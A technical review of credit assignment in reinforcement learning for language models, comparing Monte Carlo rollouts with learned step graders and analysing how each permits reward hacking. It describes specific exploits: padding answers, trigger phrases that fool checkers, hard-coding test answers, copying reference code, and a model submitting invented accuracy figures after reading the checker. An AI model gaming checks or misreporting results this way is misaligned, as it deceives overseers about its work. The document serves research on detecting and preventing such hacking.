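Dividing by the answer's length creates a small loophole. Guo and colleagues write PPO's objective with an average over each answer's tokens, so padding a wrong answer to four times its length cuts the weight of each token's credit to a quarter. The padding still gets no credit, but training discourages the mistake less. SPO-chain divides by the number of uncertain tokens instead, so filler that the policy writes with confidence doesn't dilute the credit.

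### Potential-based shaping

The cancelling sum is a case of potential-based shaping, which Setlur and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Potential-based shaping adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$, called the potential, is any fixed function of the prefix. The total reward changes by $\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished answer, the total reward changes by the same amount for all answers to a question, so the best policy remains the best.

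This guarantee covers differences in a potential, not a grader's raw step scores, which in the padding example rank the wrong answer above the right one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the guarantee as a reason to trust process reward models in general, and lists them as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer.

### The same gradient at a different scale

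Suppose developers add the policy's own advantage, times a weight $\alpha$, to the ordinary credit for each step. With $g$ for the policy gradient and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for the value after the step, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha A(s_t,a_t)\big)u_t\Big]=(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,u_t\Big]=(1+\alpha)\,g.$$

The first equality holds because $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the advantage plus $V(s_t)$, and $V(s_t)$ is a baseline that contributes nothing on average. The bonus makes the gradient step longer but leaves its direction unchanged.

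The result is the same if the bonus counts as reward and each step collects all the later bonuses as well. The amount from step $t$ onwards is then

$$R+\alpha\big(R-V(s_t)\big)=(1+\alpha)R-\alpha V(s_t),$$

and the last term is again a baseline. Both calculations hold the values fixed during the update, as training software does. If the values changed along with the policy, the expected total bonus would be zero for every policy, since the average mark minus the value of the question is zero by definition.

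VinePPO uses the advantages in place of other credit instead of adding them to it, so no rescaling occurs. Adding them would also weaken any penalty for moving away from the starting model, relative to the reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues subtract such a penalty, and a bonus with $\alpha=1$ would halve its relative size. The policy could then move further from the starting model, but still towards a higher outcome reward.

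Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each extra term in a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer opportunities. The policy's own advantages avoid this trade-off because they give each step its own credit without adding a term to the objective. This is why Kazemnejad and colleagues describe VinePPO as optimising a given reward "instead of designing new ones".

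Rollouts can stop protecting against padding if a developer treats each step's credit as a reward and sums it over the rest of the answer. TreeRL compares each step's value with the average for the question and with the previous step's value, then adds the two differences. If this credit is applied only to its own step, it gives twice the ordinary gradient on average, ignoring TreeRL's weighting and the errors of small trees. Summing the credits would reward padding even without a learned grader. For example, if the question's value is 0.5 and an opening has raised it to 0.8, each later empty step would add 0.3, and ten would add 3.

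### What differencing does for a learned grader

A developer could subtract neighbouring scores from a learned grader in the same way, and the intermediate scores would cancel in the sum just as well, so rollouts aren't the only way to prevent padding. This argument doesn't extend to text that the grader overrates. The table lists ways to use a grader that predicts the chance of success. Filler here means text that leaves the grader's prediction unchanged.

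| Use of the grader's scores | Does filler pay? | Does overrated text pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the raw scores | Yes | Yes |
| Add up the differences, keeping the grader's score for the finished answer | No | Yes, at the end of the answer |
| Credit each step with its own difference, with the mark in place of the final score | No | Yes, at any step |
| Credit each step with all the differences from there on, with the mark in place of the final score | No | No |

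Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 and the phrase "By a well-known result" lowers it to 0.4, because the policy then tends to misremember the result. The grader overrates the phrase and predicts 0.9, then predicts the correct 0.4 after the next step. If each step gets only the change in the grader's prediction across that step, the phrase gets +0.4 and the next step gets −0.5. The total of −0.1 is correct, but the policy still learns to write the phrase, because the phrase gets 0.4 more than any harmless alternative. The −0.5 doesn't offset this, because it goes to the next step, where the policy gets the same penalty whatever it writes and so learns nothing about what to write there.

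If each step's credit is the sum of all the later differences, the phrase gets the final mark minus 0.5, which averages −0.1. The grader then acts as a baseline, like PPO's critic at λ = 1. A baseline can't bias the policy's training, but it also adds no information about which step helped, and the credit is as noisy as the final mark.

Rollouts also give the phrase an average credit of −0.1, assigned to that step alone. Sampling can therefore credit each step separately and avoid a lasting preference for overrated text, while a faulty grader can't do both. The padding problem alone would not justify the extra compute, since subtraction solves it with almost none.

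### When another model writes the continuations

The gradient result depends on the policy generating its own continuations. Setlur and colleagues deliberately break this condition by adding a prover's progress to the policy's value, $Q^{\pi}+\alpha A^{\mu}$.

| Step | Policy's chance of success | Prover's chance of success | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant substitution | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Routine calculation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

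The prover's progress on a step is its chance of reaching a correct answer after the step minus its chance before it. The starting chance is the same for both steps, so the sums rank them correctly for $\alpha=1$. The policy is more likely to reach a correct answer after the calculation, but training favours the substitution. This may help if the policy later learns to finish the solution after the substitution. Otherwise, the policy gets more reward but fewer correct answers.

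The prover's influence comes from crediting each step only with its own progress. Setlur and colleagues' training objective holds fixed the prefixes that the policy visits, so a step gets no credit for later progress. If it did, the prover's values would cancel, leaving only a baseline. That would remove both the possible harm and the help with exploration that the prover was meant to provide.

Guo and colleagues propose a compromise that needs no second model. Their prover is the best of $N$ attempts by the current policy, so its value, $1-(1-V^{\pi})^N$, can be calculated from the policy's own value, $V^{\pi}$. The prover's value rises and falls with $V^{\pi}$, so with exact values a harmful step still loses credit and an empty step still gets none. The bonus changes only how much weight each improvement gets. Guo and colleagues state that calculating the bonus from samples avoids the fitting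 errors and reward hacking of a separate reward model, but they report no test of this.

The calculation also introduces an error because the formula is curved and the estimates are noisy. If the true value is 0.1, at least one of nine attempts succeeds 61% of the time, but the formula gives only 46% on average when the value is estimated from nine continuations. More continuations reduce the error. The policy can't exploit it by padding, since the error is the same before and after an empty step.

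Cutting continuations short, or inserting a phrase before they start, has a similar effect to a change of model.

### Picking the luckiest estimate

Each step's estimate may be unbiased, but the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose five possible next steps all have a true value of 0.5, and each is estimated from nine continuations. The highest estimate will average 0.69. A search that keeps that step and trains the policy to imitate it is rewarding chance, because the step is no better than the other four.

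Methods that keep only the branch with the highest average reward can pick one whose continuations succeeded by luck. The risk is greatest when some branches have few continuations. If a branch has a true value of 0.5 and two continuations, both succeed 25% of the time, whereas all nine continuations of a branch with a true value of 0.8 succeed only 13% of the time, so these methods often pick the worse branch. VinePPO avoids this because it trains on every sampled step, including the unlucky ones, so the errors cancel. TreeRL and SPO-tree also train on both poor and good branches.

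Suppose a step with a true success rate of 0.5 is chosen because its first rollouts happened to score well. New rollouts from that step will correct the overestimate, because their average will be close to 0.5 regardless of the earlier results. A deterministic grader run again on the same text would return the same inflated score. Choosing steps by their rollout scores therefore wastes training on mediocre steps, but it doesn't teach the policy to produce a particular type of text that gets inflated scores.

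### No direct comparison yet

Hou and colleagues call the step signals in TreeRL "inherently resistant to reward hacking" because they come from the current policy and need no reward model. Their experiments compare tree search with sampling answers independently and test different credit formulas, but don't include a run with a process reward model. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced Tree-GRPO, also derives its step signals from differences between branches. It justifies the method by more efficient sampling and finer-grained credit assignment rather than by a measurement of reward hacking.

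The relevant evidence comes from separate sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Outcome reward alone | Values from rollouts | Learned step grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tiwari and colleagues | No | No | Yes |

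None of these groups trained the same model with both rollouts and a step grader, though another group may have. Comparing results across rows is unreliable. VinePPO's accuracy held up over eight passes through the training questions, while Cheng and colleagues' runs with summed step scores collapsed within 25 steps. But the two used different models, data and settings, and training on the outcome reward alone was stable in both. VinePPO's stability may simply come from its objective, as expected from the gradient argument.

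The gradient argument also implies that rollouts can't provide any information beyond the outcome checker's marks. The grader that Rahman and colleagues trained led to higher accuracy than true final answers did. If that grader's judgements carried useful information about the reasoning, switching to rollouts would lose that information.

An experiment to isolate the effect would start every run from the same model and use the same questions, step boundaries and outcome checker. Only the source of the step credit would change.

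| Run | Source of step credit | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Marks only | Final mark, equal for all tokens | How much hacking the outcome checker allows by itself |
| Fresh rollouts | Differences in counts from the current policy | Whether sampling adds any hacking to that |
| Refitted grader | Differences in predictions, with the grader refitted to new rollouts each round | The effect of a trained scorer with up-to-date data |
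| Fixed grader | The same, with the grader fitted once at the start | The effect of going out of date |
| Summed grader | Raw scores of the fixed grader, added up | The effect of paying for every step |

In each run, researchers would track the number of steps and the share that are empty. People, or a stricter checker not used in training, would also judge samples of the answers. For steps that become more common during training, researchers could sample a few hundred continuations from just before and just after each step, then compare the change in value with the credit the step received. A scorer with exploitable errors should overrate these steps in particular, while errors in fresh rollouts should average zero on them.

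The runs would need to be long, because one of Cheng and colleagues' runs that included true answers looked healthy for 360 steps before it collapsed. At the speed Kazemnejad and colleagues report for their small model, 500 rounds of VinePPO on competition problems would take about 53 hours on four A100 chips, so a university laboratory could do the experiment. Each run would need to be repeated several times to distinguish a real difference from an unlucky collapse.

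## The check on the final answer remains exploitable

Monte Carlo rollouts remove the need for a learned process reward model, but an outcome checker still scores every rollout. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the value of a prefix is the probability that the checker will accept the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. Sampling more continuations makes the estimate of this probability more precise but does not correct the checker's errors.

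### How a checker's mistakes reach the steps

Starting from a prefix $s$, let $c(s)$ be the chance that the policy finishes correctly. Let $f^+(s)$ be the chance that it finishes wrongly and the checker accepts the answer, and $f^-(s)$ the chance that it finishes correctly and the checker rejects it. Then

$$V(s)=c(s)+f^+(s)-f^-(s),\qquad A=\Delta c+\Delta f^+-\Delta f^-,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change across a step. Mistakes that are equally likely before and after a step cancel. A step gets undeserved credit when it makes a false acceptance more likely.

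In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is right, while systematic errors also depend on the question or the answer's content. Suppose a checker accepts a random 10% of wrong answers and rejects a random 20% of right ones. The value is then $0.1+0.7\,c(s)$, so every advantage shrinks to 70% of its true size and the steps keep their ranking. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy.

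Systematic errors can do much more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of decimals with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi list the accuracies as 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for an exact checker. The model could add "Certainly" and still do the sum, but to include "python" it wrote imitation code followed by an invented output.

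### Answer matching

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58%. A checker with 1/2 in its key may reject 0.5, and rollouts then give less credit to the step that switches to decimals. The policy learns to write fractions instead, which does little harm.

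Averaging over continuations doesn't remove such errors, because answers to the same question tend to share a format. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 questions and found a correlation of $\rho=0.53$ between the checker's errors within a group. With $K$ answers, the number of independent answers that would average out the errors equally well is

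$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

Eight answers provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If the same correlation held for continuations from a prefix, nine continuations would also be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them would be equivalent to more than 1.9. Xin cautions that some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between questions. The harm is also smaller than these figures suggest because errors shared by the continuations from before and after a step cancel in the advantage.

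False acceptances are rare but do occur. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar flaw with a checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. Rollouts wouldn't have helped at that point, because every step gets zero credit when all nine continuations pass from every prefix.

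A lucky guess is marked correct even when the answer key is perfect. If a question has four options and the policy's reasoning leads to the right one only 10% of the time, abandoning that reasoning and guessing at random raises the chance of a correct answer to 25%, so rollouts assign the decision to guess a credit of +0.15.

False reasoning can also reach a right answer reliably. Suppose the question is how many regions a disc is divided into when straight lines join every pair of five points on its edge. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, so a policy that concludes "the number doubles each time" will answer 16, which is correct. But the rule is false, since it predicts 32 regions for six points and the maximum is 31. If careful counting succeeds half the time, the false rule raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 1 and earns +0.5, so it is rewarded like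 other wrong steps that have a high value. Adding the six-point question to the training set would penalise the rule.

### Test suites

Tests err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that was run on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For 28.5% of the tasks, it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Weak tests don't always damage training. In one study in the survey, they inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged. The danger is greater when the policy can read the tests and write code that handles only those cases.

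Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the policy has a 0.1 chance of passing the check without exploiting it. The GRPO column uses an assumed group average of 0.1 and omits division by the standard deviation.

| Step | Chance of passing after the step | Chance of a correct program after the step | Credit from rollouts | Credit from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
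| 1. "Count the days between two dates." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2. "Leap years need care." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3. "The tests use three pairs of dates, so store those three answers." | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4. The code with the stored answers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Step 3 lowers the chance of a correct program by 0.1 and raises the chance of a false acceptance by 1.0, so its advantage is 0.9. The estimate is unusually precise. With nine continuations, the standard error of the pass rate is 0.1 before the step and zero after it, because every continuation then passes.

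Rollouts can also reward steps that lead towards an exploit. If reading the test file makes the policy more likely to store the answers, reading it earns credit, even in a response that goes on to solve the task without exploiting the check.

A formal proof checker is much stricter than a test suite, but it certifies only the statement it is given. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a problem is badly translated into a formal statement, a valid proof of that statement doesn't solve the intended problem.

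### Learned judges

When no answer key or test suite can check the answer, developers can ask a language model to judge it. If the judge's verdict on the same text varies at random, sampling several continuations averages out some of the variation, but it doesn't correct for text that the judge consistently overrates.

Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on competition problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

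Rollouts penalise a policy for stopping after a promising first sentence when an exact checker grades the answer, but they reward it for stopping there when a judge accepts that sentence alone. If the policy would otherwise satisfy the judge 40% of the time, stopping raises its success rate from 0.4 to 1, for a reward of +0.6.

Sampling may also push developers towards weaker judges, because it requires many more verdicts. With nine continuations per prefix, a ten-step answer requires 90 verdicts in addition to the one on the answer itself. Egashira and colleagues note that the best language models may be too expensive to use as checkers even in ordinary training, and smaller ones may have more systematic errors.

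*DeepSeek-R1* reports over-optimisation of a reward model that scored only the final summary after the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI trained it to reward helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses labelled by another language model. The developers also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't simply favour long ones. Even so, the helpfulness reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. If this reward model had been used to score rollouts, its errors would have carried over to the scores of individual steps.

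### Whether sharper credit teaches an exploit faster

GRPO and rollouts reinforce the same exploits on average, because both estimate the policy gradient for the same outcome reward, apart from GRPO's rescaling. But the model could learn an exploit faster with one than with the other. In the date example, both give the special-casing step a credit of 0.9, but GRPO also gives 0.9 to every other step. In an answer of 20 equally long steps, the exploit would get a twentieth of the total credit from GRPO and all of it from rollouts. VinePPO rescales the credit in each batch to a fixed spread, so concentrating it on one step could make that step more probable sooner.

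Exploits may benefit more than honest work from Monte Carlo rollouts. With nine continuations per estimate, an exploit that raises the value from 0.1 to 1.0 produces an increase nine times its standard error. When an honest step raises the value from 0.4 to 0.5, the standard error is 0.23, more than twice the increase. The exploit's effect can therefore be detectable in a single answer, while gradual progress is detectable only over many.

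This is an inference, and one argument against it is that sharper credit should also speed up the learning of legitimate solutions. If the policy's chance of passing legitimately reaches 0.9 before it discovers the exploit, special-casing receives only +0.1 credit. The outcome then depends on whether the policy learns legitimate solutions or the exploit first.

The closest test compares GRPO with GiGPO, which credits single actions. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models to move around small grids drawn in text. In one grid, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but a hidden safety score always counts it as a fault. Models trained with either method settled on the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models never tried the safe route, so crediting single actions could not reinforce it. The result fits the prediction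 that both methods favour the same exploits, but the experiment didn't use Monte Carlo rollouts, and it compared the models' final behaviour rather than how fast they learned it.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read images and text, giving a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. A stronger model classified 67% to 68% of RLOO's answers as reward hacking, compared with 48% to 53% of GRPO's. Yao and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's precise advantage estimates, which pass on an extreme reward efficiently, while GRPO's normalisation dilutes it.

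However, both methods give every token in an answer the same credit, so the experiment provides little evidence about crediting individual steps. The size of the updates may explain the gap. If one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase, the standard formulas give it a credit of 6 under RLOO and 2.6 under GRPO.

GRPO can also learn an exploit quickly without finer credit. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), each run lasted 20 rounds and used only 320 answers. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The starting model already exploited the checker in about 39% of its answers, so finer credit had little room to speed up learning.

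How often an exploit appears at the start of training probably matters more when the exploit is rare. Egashira and colleagues found in their experiments that the loss of accuracy depended on how often the trigger word appeared at the start and how much advantage it gave. If an exploit has a 1% chance of appearing in any one sample, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of eight answers will include it, and about a 60% chance that at least one of 90 continuations will. VinePPO doesn't train on its continuations, so it would credit only the steps that led to the exploit, but tree methods would train on the exploit itself.

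A direct test could use the arithmetic tasks of Egashira and colleagues, where an exact checker can run alongside the faulty one. Researchers would train the same model once with GRPO and once with VinePPO, count the updates until half the answers contain the trigger, and compare the honest accuracy at that point.

### Exploits in training without a step grader

Several policies trained with GRPO and no step grader have learned to exploit the outcome checker. *CAPO* (2025) argues that GRPO owes much of its success to a simple, direct reward that is robust against hacking, whereas auxiliary models that supply finer credit can be exploited. This argument holds for exploits of a step grader, such as padding, but not for exploits of the outcome checker.

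In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics chips. The checker compared each program's output and speed with those of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion weights often copied the reference or called it from its own program. These programs produced correct output, although the model had written no new code for the chip.

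Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't solve a task without copying, the copied programs may be the only ones in the group to earn a reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately. With one success in a group of 16, that answer's credit is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group succeeds. A stronger starting model reduced the problem but didn't end it. On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model rewrote the easy ones and left those that needed more computation to PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations.

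Agents with access to files and the internet have more ways to avoid the work. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a coding agent on bugs that other researchers had inserted into real Python projects. The agent sometimes looked up the original code in the project's version history or downloaded it from the internet. Better tests would not have caught this, because the submitted code could be entirely correct. After the team hid the version history and blocked most network access, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%.

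*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 finished models took shortcuts in tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and no learned reward model. The table gives the percentage of runs that contained an exploit. The hard versions of the tasks took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

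| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 0.6 | 13.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1 to 2.6 | 10.0 to 18.5 |
| Hard versions | 3.9 | 22.3 |

In one case, R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

Thaman calls the comparison strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploits, but cautions that the two models differ throughout their training after pretraining. For instance, V3's training examples may have taught it to follow instructions more faithfully. The benchmark also tests finished models on new tasks, so it doesn't show which exploits R1-Zero's training rewarded.

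Hardening the environment reduced exploits much more than changing the credit method is likely to. Stricter checks and less access to files cut the average exploit rate of the 13 models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while their success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

### Tasks without a reliable checker

There may be no reliable way to score a finished essay or piece of advice, and without scores, rollouts have nothing to average. A developer could sample a hundred endings to an essay and still have no estimate of the opening paragraph's value. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek-AI relied on supervised examples produced with human annotators and kept reinforcement learning brief.

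A common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in medicine and science by having a panel of stronger models review the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, the panel rejected about 39% of these judgments early in training and about 64% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it rejected 15% to 21% in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore made fewer errors at the start and also kept the policy from exploiting it more as training went on.

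Rollouts could divide a rubric score among the steps of an answer as they divide a right-or-wrong mark. The score would still contain the judge's errors, so choosing a good judge matters more here than choosing how to assign credit.

### Judging the reasoning itself

Some exploits can't be detected from the final answer. The false doubling rule produces the right number, and Agent Lightning's agents could submit the right code. Yao and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about a chart correctly but invented the visual evidence. In these cases only the reasoning or the agent's actions reveal the problem, which is a strong argument for judging them too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that checkers for mathematics and code can reward a right decision but can't reward reaching it for the right reasons.

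Thaman found that models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of exploit episodes. A judge that reads the reasoning could catch many of these exploits, but penalising them in training might also teach the policy to leave out the rationale.

The main objection to judging the reasoning is that it gives the policy another check to exploit, as the padded answers in the runs of Rahman and colleagues showed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also tested judges that were too lenient. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against weakened checks of its reasons and separately scored every answer with an exact check. Training on one lenient check led to a lower true reward than training on the exact check in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most. The policy exploited a second lenient check even more. The exact check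 was possible because the rules for the decisions existed as program code, which is rarely true of ordinary reasoning.

Developers could make the judge part of the outcome checker, so that an answer passes only if its result is right and the judge finds no flaw in the reasoning. Rollouts would then credit steps according to both the result and the judge's verdict, and padding would still earn nothing on average. In the five-point problem, suppose the judge catches the false doubling rule 80% of the time. The step that states the rule then lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.2, so it earns −0.3 instead of +0.5. But if the policy learns a wording that the judge always accepts, such as "by the standard doubling theorem", the step earns +0.5 again.
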